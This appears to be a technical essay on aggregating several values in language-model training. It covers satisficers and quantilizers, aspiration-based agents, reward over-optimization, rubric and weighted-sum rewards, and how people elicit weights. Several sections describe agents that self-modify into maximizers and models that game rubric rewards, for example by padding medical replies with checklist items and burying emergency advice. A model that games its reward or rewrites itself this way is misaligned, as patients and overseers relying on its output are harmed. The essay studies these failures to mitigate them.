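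A value can still have a natural "enough." If a reply only has to fit on a phone screen, cutting it from 80 words to 50 may not help anybody. The shorter reply is then no better, so a premise of the objection fails, and a maximizer with an accurate utility function would not prefer it either. This argument works only where the value levels off.

Even a developer who can see every score may not know which policy is better, because the scores may be inaccurate. If replies that exploit a reward model's errors tend to score above 90, a reply that scores 95 may be worse than one that scores 80. Over-optimization makes this a practical concern for language models. This is a reason to be wary of extreme scores, but it doesn't justify treating all scores above a target as equally good, since 75 is probably better than 70 in a range where the reward model is reliable.

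When a model serves several values, another answer is that undominated policies such as B, C and D may have no overall ranking. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that rational agents need not have preferences that a single utility function can represent, and that some human values may have no common measure. If they are right, a developer can choose C over D without rejecting a policy known to be better.

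This defence doesn't extend to dominated policies, which a plain satisficer may also choose. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, objects that every version of the moral theory he considers lets people bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. With targets of 50 for both values, a developer who already had policy B could replace it with F, losing 25 points of helpfulness and 2 of harmlessness, and still meet both targets. Richard Yetter Chappell has tried to rescue the theory by limiting the effort that morality can demand and requiring people to do as much good as they can within that limit. Slater remains unpersuaded in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*. A developer with a list of policies can fix the problem more easily by deleting the dominated ones before applying the targets.

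### Satisficers that build maximizers

Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* challenges the hope that an agent with a target of nine paperclips won't turn the world into paperclips, as a maximizer might. His satisficer accepts any action that raises its expected utility to a set level. If utility is the number of paperclips and the level is nine, a 90% chance of ten paperclips is enough.

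Suppose the agent can build a maximizer with the same utility function, or rewrite itself as one. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so letting it take over cannot lower the expected number of paperclips, unless others punish the agent for being a maximizer. If any plan reaches the target of 9, building a maximizer and letting it carry out that plan does too. For an agent that can easily modify itself, this may be the simplest way to meet the target.

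A commenter on the post gave an example in which the agent has to rewrite itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, plays a game that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total is $(8 + 9)/2 = 8.5$, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for the 10 and expect $(8 + 10)/2 = 9$, so Sally can meet her target only by becoming a maximizer. She would not need to rewrite herself if she could choose a strategy for the whole game in advance, but the only strategy that meets her target is the maximizer's.

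The word "want" in the post's title is too strong for most cases. If a satisficer can reach its target level by ordinary means, becoming a maximizer is acceptable to it but no more attractive than the alternatives. Armstrong's definition does not specify how the satisficer chooses among acceptable plans. This is still a safety problem, because the acceptable plans include extreme ones.

One could instead cap the utility of each outcome, so that paperclips beyond the ninth add nothing. This rules out some wild gambles, such as a $10^{-100}$ chance of getting $10^{101}$ paperclips. That gamble has an expected total of 10 paperclips, which satisfies Armstrong's agent, but its expected utility under the cap is almost zero. However, an agent with capped utility is still maximizing expected utility, which it can always raise a little by becoming surer that it has nine paperclips, for instance by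 counting them again and again.

Another commenter objected that an agent with several targets would have less use for a maximizer, since maximizing one thing could ruin the others. In the table, maximizing helpfulness alone selects A, which scores only 40 for harmlessness. Armstrong replied that two targets can be turned into one by subtracting each target from its score, taking the smaller of the two margins, and requiring its expected value to be above zero.

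When the targets apply to averages, this requirement is stricter than the original. The equal mixture of B and D meets both targets on average, but B's smaller margin is −6 and D's is −5, so the expected smaller margin is −5.5. Armstrong's reply works if one averages the scores before taking the smaller margin, because an agent that maximizes this quantity will meet both targets if any policy can. With several targets, a satisficer therefore cannot hand over to a maximizer of one value, but it can still hand over to a maximizer of the smallest margin.

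### Quantilizers

A safer satisficer needs a rule for choosing among the acceptable options, such as choosing at random. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that observe the wrong reward in some states. Its random agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above some level, and stays there. Suppose 200 states are above that level, and only the ten with the highest observed rewards are corrupt. A maximizer would always end up in a corrupt state, while the random agent would do so 5% of the time.

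Treating all options alike works less well in the real world, where most ways to meet a target might be strange ones that no person would consider. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed sampling from a distribution that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by their likelihood. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her design, the quantilizer, which ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. With $q = 1$ it imitates people, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions that people might take.

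Write $D(a)$ for the probability of action $a$ in the trusted distribution and $Q(a)$ for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer keeps the best actions whose probabilities add up to $q$, and scales these probabilities up by $1/q$ so that they add up to one. All other actions get a probability of zero. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that $Q(a) \leq D(a)/q$ for every action, including one that straddles the cut-off. If $c(a) \geq 0$ is the harm an action does, then

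$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

With $q = 0.1$, an expected harm of 0.01 under the trusted distribution becomes at most 0.1. For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, ten of which do a harm of 1 while the rest do none. The quantilizer picks at random from the 100 with the highest utility, so its expected harm is 0.1 if all ten harmful actions are among them and 0.01 if only one is. A maximizer causes a harm of 1 if the action with the highest utility is harmful.

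The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or why. *When to use quantilization* explains why no better bound is available. If a strategy chose some action much more often than people do, all the hidden harm could come from that action. Given a limit on how much more often than people the agent may choose any action, quantilization gets the most utility because it chooses the best actions as often as the limit allows and drops the others.

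The Kullback–Leibler penalty usually used in language model training gives weaker protection against rare disasters than a quantilizer does, because the divergence is an average. If training raises the probability of one kind of reply from one in a million to one in a hundred and changes nothing else, the divergence is only about 0.08. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has a divergence of 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, yet it can't make any reply more than ten times as likely. A developer can get the same guarantee by sampling ten replies from the reference model and keeping the one that scores highest. A reply can only be chosen if it is in the sample, and the chance of this is at most ten times its original probability.

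The bound also applies to building a maximizer. According to MIRI, maximizing may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If people would release an unsupervised maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would do so at most one time in 100,000.

MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The factor can multiply across steps. An agent that quantilizes each of ten successive steps with $q = 0.1$ could make a particular sequence of actions up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. This matters when harmless-looking steps add up to something dangerous. Quantilizing over entire plans reduces the factor to 10, but the agent then needs a trusted distribution over those plans.

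The performance guarantee also depends on the direction in which the measured utility can be wrong. Carey splits an action's true value into a measured part and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least $-k$ under the trusted distribution. If the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average measured utility minus $k/q$, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the hidden part can be hugely positive or hugely negative, only imitation has any guarantee, because the good average of people's actions may come from large hidden benefits in the actions the quantilizer discards, while the actions it keeps do great harm. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, either maximizing or imitating has the best guarantee.

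In Carey's experiments, agents got a misleading reward in three simple simulations. In one, the agent controlled a hopping figure that was supposed to travel forward, but it was rewarded for leaning forward, so the maximizer learned to lean and fall over. The quantilizers, which imitated the human attempts with the highest measured reward, beat the maximizers in all three simulations. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also did much better at hopping than an agent that imitated all of the human attempts, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than that imitator in the other two simulations. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers only approximated the ideal one, so the results are better evidence about how hard it is to build a good quantilizer than about the guarantee.

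### Agents that aim for a set of outcomes

A quantilizer still ranks its options by one number and prefers more of it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent without that preference. The user chooses some quantities to track and specifies an aspiration set, which is a convex set of acceptable expected totals. For example, the agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any combination of apples and oranges, for at most ten euros in total. The set defines which trade-offs are acceptable, and the agent never combines the quantities into a single score.

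The agent needs a model of its environment that lists the possible states, the actions, and the probability of each next state. It can then work backwards from the end of the task to compute the expected total of each quantity under any fixed policy, starting from any state. For $d$ quantities, the algorithm uses $d+1$ reference policies. Mixtures of these policies can produce any combination of expected totals in the region whose corners are the policies' own totals, which is an interval for one quantity and a triangle for two. To find suitable policies, the algorithm picks a point that is both acceptable and achievable, then searches in different directions until the totals of the policies it has found surround that point.

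*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, an overview of the project, begins with one quantity and a single target value. The method is easiest to follow with one quantity and a target interval, where the reference policies are the ones with the lowest and highest expected totals. Suppose an agent has to bring home between 9 and 11 apples on average. It can go to a corner shop, where its later choices allow an expected total of 0 to 4 apples, to a market, which allows 4 to 14, or to a wholesaler, which allows 12 to 20.

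The agent first picks a candidate freely from all its actions. If it picks the market, the interval from 9 to 11 already fits and the agent goes there. If it picks the wholesaler, it must shift the interval up to 12–14 to make it fit. It then needs a counteracting action on the low side, such as the corner shop, for which it shifts the interval down to 2–4. It goes to the wholesaler with probability $p$ and to the corner shop otherwise. The shifted intervals are centred on 13 and 3, and the original on 10, so the agent solves $13p + 3(1-p) = 10$ and gets $p = 0.7$. The weighted average of the two intervals is then 9 to 11, as required.

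Suppose the agent goes to the wholesaler, where stocks are equally likely to be low, allowing a total of 12 to 16, or high, allowing 12 to 24. Its current aim, 13, is one eighth of the way from 12 to 20, so it aims one eighth of the way along whichever range it finds. Its new aim is 12.5 if stocks are low and 13.5 if they are high, which average 13. If stocks are high, it can keep an interval of the same width, 12.5 to 14.5. If they are low, an interval that wide around 12.5 would extend below 12, so the agent shrinks it to 12 to 13. The agent repeats these steps with the new interval at every state until the task ends.

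When there are several quantities, $d$ in all, the agent picks one candidate action freely and $d+1$ others to counteract it. It shifts and shrinks the aspiration set to fit each candidate, then chooses among them with probabilities that keep the average inside the original set and make the free candidate as likely as possible. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals end up in the aspiration set if some mixture of the reference policies could achieve this at the start.

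An upper limit on apples rules out the simplest way for a satisficer to go wrong, which is to always collect as many as it can. But the guarantee covers only the average. An agent that sometimes uses the wholesaler and sometimes the corner shop may never bring home between 9 and 11 apples. It could also average 10 by taking, with a probability of one in 100,000, an extreme action that yields a million apples, and otherwise bringing home none. The aspiration set makes such an action rare but does not forbid it. An upper limit also does not stop an agent from getting exactly ten apples by harmful means, unless the user has thought to measure the harm.

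Dima and colleagues hope to deal with these risks by using the agent's freedom to choose among candidates. The agent could prefer actions that keep the total predictable or stay close to what a person would do. It could also avoid states that would let it cause great disorder in its surroundings, measured by the entropy of the most unpredictable future it could bring about. They suggest making actions that score worse on these measures less likely, rather than minimizing any measure outright, which would bring back the dangers of maximization. These preferences are heuristics, with no theorem showing that an agent that follows them is safe, and the agent may have to take a counteracting action that scores badly on them.

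The method would be hard to apply to a language model. It requires an environment that the agent fully knows and in which it can never return to an earlier state. A conversation never returns to an earlier state, since every new word makes the text longer, but nobody knows the probabilities of what the user will write next. The computation also grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can write about $10^{47}$ different replies of ten fragments. Dima and colleagues suggest learning the reference policies approximately instead of computing them, and report encouraging preliminary experiments with one quantity. The expected totals would then be estimates, so the agent could miss its aspiration set when they are wrong.

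## What happens when a model is trained on a weighted sum

The best-known evidence that training on a score can backfire comes from experiments with a single score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, treated its score as the true one, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then trained a language model to maximize the score from one of the smaller models. That score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

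This over-optimization involved only one score, so a weighted sum can't have caused it. Summing several scores may bring two further problems. High scores on some values can compensate for failure on another, and training may mostly improve whichever values are easiest to improve, even if the developer cares more about the others.

### Thirty criteria added together

Many developers now train models on open-ended questions using rubrics, which are checklists of criteria written for each question. A medical rubric might include a criterion that the reply tells a parent when to call an ambulance. A judge model marks which criteria a reply satisfies, and the reward is the total weight of those criteria divided by the maximum possible. This is a weighted sum with dozens of small values instead of two or three large ones.

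*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests what such training does to medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical questions with about 30 criteria each. They graded it in two ways on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations. "Coverage" is the score on detailed criteria specific to each question, like those used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. A model twice the size showed the same pattern.

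After training, the model wrote almost four times as much. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in a long text. The grader was another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agrees with individual physicians nearly as well as they agree with each other. When two judges compared replies without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 94%.

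Before any training, the experimenters exposed the incentive by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a checklist item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, high-risk test added only 0.3. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1 points by which a harmless paraphrase moved it. A reply could therefore omit the key advice, name one more checklist item and still receive a higher reward.

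The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what the patient should do next. A reply earns a group's weight only if it satisfies every criterion in the group. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the reply fail the whole group.

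To see how grouping changes the incentive, let $p_i$ be the probability that a reply satisfies criterion $i$, and assume that these probabilities are independent. The expected reward rises with $p_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{w_i}{W} \;\text{ under a sum, and }\; \frac{w_k}{W}\prod_{j \neq i} p_j \;\text{ in group } k$$

Here $W$ is the total weight, $w_k$ is the group's weight, and the product covers the other criteria in the group. Suppose there are ten equally weighted criteria, and the model advises drinking fluids in 50% of its responses and gets the referral right in 10%. Under a sum, always mentioning fluids raises the expected reward by 5 points out of 100. If the two criteria form a group, the increase is only 1 point.

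The table shows the medical results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The figures for trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria counted three times | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
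| Weighted sum, small penalty for leaving the reference model (0.01) | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, larger penalty (0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion for appropriateness added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
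| ProRubric, partial credit within groups | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, one criterion for appropriateness added | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

### How much of the damage comes from adding

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost, or about a third. This is good evidence that the weighted sum caused part of the loss. The obvious alternatives explain much less. Replies that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, and tripling the weights of the critical criteria didn't help. The larger penalty for moving away from the reference model restored most of the appropriateness, but it also removed two thirds of the gain in coverage, because the model had barely changed. The result also held with another judge, GPT-5.6-luna, which gave lower scores throughout. By its grades, grouping recovered about 40% of the loss.

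Even so, most of the loss remained. The model trained with ProRubric scored 36.8, far below its untrained score of 54.1. One reason is that the groups' weights are still added together, so a reply can score higher by covering more material. Another is that the rubrics leave things out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud et al., 2026) had reported a similar reversal and attributed it to rubrics that omit important mistakes. The table supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation about as well as the paper's own. Adding one heavily weighted criterion, which asks the reply to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2 points without any grouping. Combining ProRubric with the extra criterion recovered 17.1 points.

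The results also don't show that all-or-nothing rules are needed. Partial credit within groups worked as well as ProRubric's strict version, and so did asking the judge for one overall score, which uses no thresholds. None of these rewards gives points for a criterion in isolation.

On a separate measure of appropriateness, used for all four domains tested, training on a sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. Nobody has explained the improvement in writing. In science, most criteria require an actual derivation, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases, but adding correct material that nobody had asked for still raised the reward. Whether the longer science answers were worse also depends on the judge. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always preferred them, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred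 the untrained model's answers in 90% of decided pairs.

A much simpler method beat all of these rewards in medicine. The experimenters trained the model to imitate sample replies. The dataset's creators had chosen each sample as the best of six by rubric score. The model's appropriateness rose to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Choosing the best of a few replies by a flawed score seems to have been harmless here, although the quality of the samples must also have helped. But the larger model lost 12 points on a test of graduate-level science, whereas it gained about seven when trained with either sum or with ProRubric.

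### When one value is easier than another

*GDPO* describes an experiment with only two values, one much easier to satisfy than the other. NVIDIA researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a second reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, the model solved 55.4% of the problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but 85.6% of its answers were too long. With equal weights, training cut the share of long answers to 2.1% and accuracy to 50.2%. Halving the weight on length barely changed the share of long answers (2.3%), though accuracy was somewhat higher (52.1%). The share of long answers clearly rose only when the length weight was 0.25, reaching 4.9%, with accuracy at 53.3%.

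On these figures, the model followed the weights it was given, although the paper concludes that it often pursues the easier reward regardless of them. With a weight of 0.5 on length, shortening the answers added about 0.42 to the average reward, and the lost accuracy subtracted about 0.03. Shortening would have raised the total reward at any length weight above roughly 0.04, and the lowest weight tested was six times that. A developer who expects a weight of 0.5 to put accuracy first has overestimated how much accuracy the model loses by shortening its answers.

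The researchers' solution is to pay the easy reward only if the hard one reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \geq t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A short answer then gets no extra reward unless it is correct. How well this works depends on the training algorithm. The usual algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), generates several answers to each problem, adds up each answer's rewards and rescales the totals within the group. If there are two answers and one gets no reward, the other ends up with the same advantage whether it got one reward or both. GDPO preserves this difference by rescaling each reward separately before adding them.

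With GDPO and equal weights, the threshold brought the results closer to the intended priority. It raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's level, but also raised the share of long answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, the threshold gave 53.3% accuracy and 29.2% long answers. Lowering the weight to 0.25 worked better there, giving the same accuracy with far fewer long answers. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so a difference of three percentage points is about one problem.

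*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao et al., 2026) keeps the sum but lets its weights change during training. For each criterion, the method estimates how fully the model's better replies already satisfy it, as a number $P$ between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the criterion's weight by about $(1-P)^2$ and rescales all the weights to keep their total the same. A criterion with $P = 0.9$ gets a factor of 0.01 and one with $P = 0.5$ gets 0.25, so the second criterion's weight relative to the first becomes 25 times as large. Qwen3-8B trained this way on general instructions passed 42.6% of the hard criteria, compared with 35.9% under fixed weights. Its pass rate on easy criteria stayed at about 88%, and its replies were a quarter shorter. As with a target level, the model gains little by improving on a value it already nearly satisfies, but no one has to set the level in advance.

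### Gates and vetoes

A developer can also keep the sum but make it depend on a few requirements. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the criteria for questions about images into essential and additional ones. The reward is a weighted sum, but it drops to zero if the reply scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or gets only partial credit on two or more. Compared with rewarding the final answer alone, their method raised average results on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. The method also changed how the judge checked replies and how scores were scaled, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the zero-reward rule.

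*CARE* (Li, Song et al., 2026) tests this more directly. It identifies replies that meet the wording of a criterion but not its intent, and adds a rule against the trick. For example, one user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only a script, so the model wrote one in Python. The new rule required a broadcast script. A reply that breaks any such rule gets a reward of zero. This veto produced better results on all three benchmarks than averaging the rules with the other criteria. On InfoBench, a test of instruction following, it scored 82.9, compared with 80.8 for averaging.

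A veto also makes a mistaken rule more harmful, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. People agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about such tricks when the judge could compare the reply with a good reference answer, but with only 67.1% when it could not. A developer without reliable reference answers would therefore give zero rewards based on many doubtful rules.

### What sums do well

All-or-nothing rewards can leave a model with little to learn from, because GRPO and similar algorithms depend on differences in reward between replies to the same prompt. If a reply must satisfy ten criteria and has an independent 60% chance of satisfying each, only 0.6% of replies pass. In about 95% of groups of eight, every reply then gets zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Under a sum, a reply that satisfies seven criteria still scores higher than one that satisfies five. This difference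 matters most early in training, when few replies are good enough to pass.

In the medical experiments, merging a whole rubric into one pass-or-fail requirement gave every reply in a group the same reward about two thirds of the time. Final coverage was only slightly below ProRubric's (33.5 versus 35.0), and appropriateness was no lower.

Pass-or-fail marks also discard information about individual criteria. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate its confidence that each criterion was met. In one test, averaging these ratings put whole groups of replies in the right order 75.3% of the time. Counting only how many criteria passed did so 31.4% of the time, because the counts often tied. They also found that equal weights don't give criteria equal influence, because the judge separates good replies from bad ones more sharply on some criteria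 than on others. Equalizing the influence, however, reduced the share of groups ordered correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, even with the correct answers available for the adjustment. Capping how much any one criterion could contribute to the difference between two replies did help.

The broadest comparison also favours sums. Huang and colleagues trained each of three models in three ways, with a plain weighted sum, with a veto, and with a reward based on the lowest-scoring criterion. Averaged over six benchmarks, the sum scored highest at every model size, by about three to five points. However, one of the benchmarks was HealthBench, which is usually scored with the coverage measure that rose in the medical experiments while appropriateness fell.

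The same caution applies to a result against weighted sums. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained models on one group of criteria at a time, such as accuracy and then completeness. This method scored higher on HealthBench than a fixed weighted sum at four model sizes. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.716 and 0.690. They attribute the gain partly to the narrower spread of rewards under a sum, where strengths and weaknesses cancel out. The variance was 0.10 for the sum and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the separate groups of criteria. But GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group of replies, so a narrow spread alone should not weaken the training signal.

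### What target levels can fix

Target levels prevent a high score on one value from making up for a low score on another. For example, the helpfulness target ruled out policy D despite its high harmlessness. But this only works for values that have a score. The medical rubrics had no criterion against burying the key advice, so no target level on the existing criteria would have forbidden it directly.

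Targets can also help when one value is easier to improve than the others, because gains beyond its target are not rewarded. A lower weight on that value might have the same effect, but the developer would have to find it by trial and error. In the mathematics experiment, even a weight of 0.25 on length was too high to protect accuracy. A target such as "at most 10% of answers over the limit" is easier to state, though the developer still has to find out how much it reduces accuracy.

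Over-optimization is harder to prevent. A policy that reaches 66 for helpfulness by padding its replies with checklist items meets the target just as C does. A target limits the damage if the score is reliable up to the chosen level, so the developer has to find out where the score stops being reliable, which can happen early in training. In a repeat of the medical training on a sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

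## Obtaining weights from people

Weights are hard to choose, as the mathematics experiment showed, partly because they set exchange rates between points on different scores rather than measuring how important each value is in general. If helpfulness has weight $w_1$ and harmlessness has weight $w_2$, a policy that gains one point of harmlessness can lose $w_2/w_1$ points of helpfulness and keep the same total. Equal weights therefore trade one point for one point, whatever a point stands for on each score.

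Suppose the judge in the running example had graded harmlessness out of 10 instead of 100. The six policies behave as before, but A now scores 4 for harmlessness, B 6.2 and D 8.4. With equal weights of 0.5, A's total is 47, B's is 43.1 and D's is 34.2, so the choice moves from D to A, the least harmless policy. If the judge had graded out of 50, the choice would have been B. To make D the choice again on the 10-point scale, the developer could make the harmlessness weight ten times the helpfulness weight. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns planners that the ranking of options depends on the scoring scales even if they hold the weights constant.

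The range of the available options also matters. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) describes a job seeker who cares most about a high salary but wouldn't take an otherwise worse job for an extra ten Finnish marks. Decision analysts therefore define a weight as the value of moving from the worst level of one attribute to its best, compared with the same move on the other attributes. They usually rescale each attribute's scores so that the worst level is 0 and the best is 1.

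### Five ways to ask

The simplest procedure is direct rating, in which people give each value a number, for example by dividing 100 points among the values. The question does not mention the values' ranges.

In swing weighting, the developer compares improvements across the full range of each score. The developer imagines a policy with the worst scores in the table, 40 for helpfulness and 40 for harmlessness, and decides which score to raise to its best level first. Suppose the developer would rather raise helpfulness to 90 than harmlessness to 92. The developer then gives the change in helpfulness 100 points and judges the change in harmlessness to be worth 80. Dividing both by 180 gives weights of 0.56 and 0.44. B's helpfulness is 80% of the way from worst to best and its harmlessness is 42% of the way, so its total is 0.56 × 0.80 + 0.44 × 0.42 = 0.63. D gets 0.60 and A gets 0.56, so the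 developer should choose B. With these weights, one point on the original harmlessness scale is worth 0.77 points on the helpfulness scale.

The trade-off method looks for that exchange rate directly by having the developer construct two equally good policies. The analyst starts with B, which scores 80 for helpfulness and 62 for harmlessness, lowers its helpfulness to 60, and asks how high harmlessness would have to be to make up for the loss. If the developer answers 88, then 26 points of harmlessness are worth 20 points of helpfulness, again a rate of 0.77. D has a helpfulness of 60 but only 84 for harmlessness, so B is better. This calculation assumes that every point on a score is worth the same. If the value of a score levels off, the analyst first has to find out how the value changes with the score.

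SMART, the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique, works upwards from the bottom. The developer ranks the changes from worst to best, gives the least important one 10 points, and gives the others more in proportion. A later version, SMARTER, uses only the ranking. With $n$ values, the one in place $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=i}^{n}\frac{1}{k}$$

Rank-order centroid weights are the average of all the sets of weights that agree with a ranking of the values. For two values, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. In the running example, with helpfulness ranked first, these weights lead to choosing A, although the same developer's swing weights led to choosing B.

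In the analytic hierarchy process, or AHP, the developer compares the values two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose there are three values, in the order helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, and the comparisons are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 4 \\ 1/2 & 1 & 3 \\ 1/4 & 1/3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 2 in the top row means helpfulness is twice as important as harmlessness. For a matrix of this size, one can find the weights by multiplying the three entries in each row, taking the cube root of each product, and dividing each root by the sum of all three roots. This gives 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12.

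The answers do not quite fit together. If helpfulness is twice as important as harmlessness, which is three times as important as brevity, the entry for helpfulness against brevity should be 6, not 4. Thomas Saaty, who developed the method, measured such contradictions with a consistency ratio:

$$CR = \frac{(\lambda_{\max} - n)/(n-1)}{RI}$$

Multiplying the matrix by the weights scales them by a factor $\lambda_{\max}$, which equals $n$ if the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. $RI$ is the average of the numerator for matrices with random entries, about 0.58 when $n = 3$. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is 3.018, so the ratio is 0.016, well under Saaty's usual limit of 0.1. If the developer had called helpfulness and brevity equally important, the ratio would have been 0.32, and they would have had to reconsider the answers.

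People's answers can be consistent even when they were asked the wrong question. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, point out that AHP comparisons typically leave out the ranges, and they consider the meaning of AHP weights less clear than that of weights tied to a range. The scale also limits the weights, so that with ten values, none can have a weight above 0.5, however much the developer cares about it.

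### How the answers go wrong

People tend to keep the same weights when the ranges change. Suppose the developer who chose B by swing weighting now removes A as too harmful and F as dominated. The range of harmlessness scores shrinks from 52 points to 30, while the range of helpfulness scores shrinks only from 50 to 40. To keep the same exchange rate between the two, the developer has to raise the weight on helpfulness from 0.56 to 0.63. If the weight stays at 0.56, removing A and F makes D overtake B.

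Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges in an experiment and found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collects such results on an index from 0 (no adjustment) to 1 (full adjustment). Von Nitzsch and Weber's average was 0.34. An adjustment of that size would raise the helpfulness weight only to 0.58, and D would still win. The wording of the question makes a large difference. In the experiments in Fischer (1995), *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, the index was 0.12 for direct rating, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for the trade-off method.

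Even an index of 0.62 may be too low. Monat imagines a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and is choosing among three cars that cost \$15,900, \$16,000 and \$16,100. Rescaling turns the \$200 difference into the full distance from worst to best. Without adjustment, the cheapest car wins easily, although it has the worst fuel economy and style and performs no better than the middle-priced car. With an index of 0.62, it still wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

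These people might reasonably keep their weights the same when an option leaves the list if they have a typical range in mind. But von Nitzsch and Weber also tried weights based on an intuitive range and did not find them superior. And if the typical range differs from the range used for the scores, the weights will be wrong even if the person's views are stable.

Weights also depend on how finely the values are divided. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight three objectives described by three, four, five or six attributes in all. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. In data that Pöyhönen presents, one of two objectives had an average weight of 0.53 when people weighted it as a whole. When they weighted its four parts and the other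 objective's two parts, its total rose to 0.64.

A formula can produce this effect without any human error. Suppose helpfulness ranks above harmlessness, so SMARTER gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the developer splits harmlessness into avoiding dangerous advice and avoiding insults, and both still rank below helpfulness, the weights become 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, which raises harmlessness from 0.25 to 0.39 in total. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) warns about weights based on rankings for this reason. The rubrics used to train language models carry a similar risk, since a value covered by twelve criteria can easily get more total weight than one covered by three.

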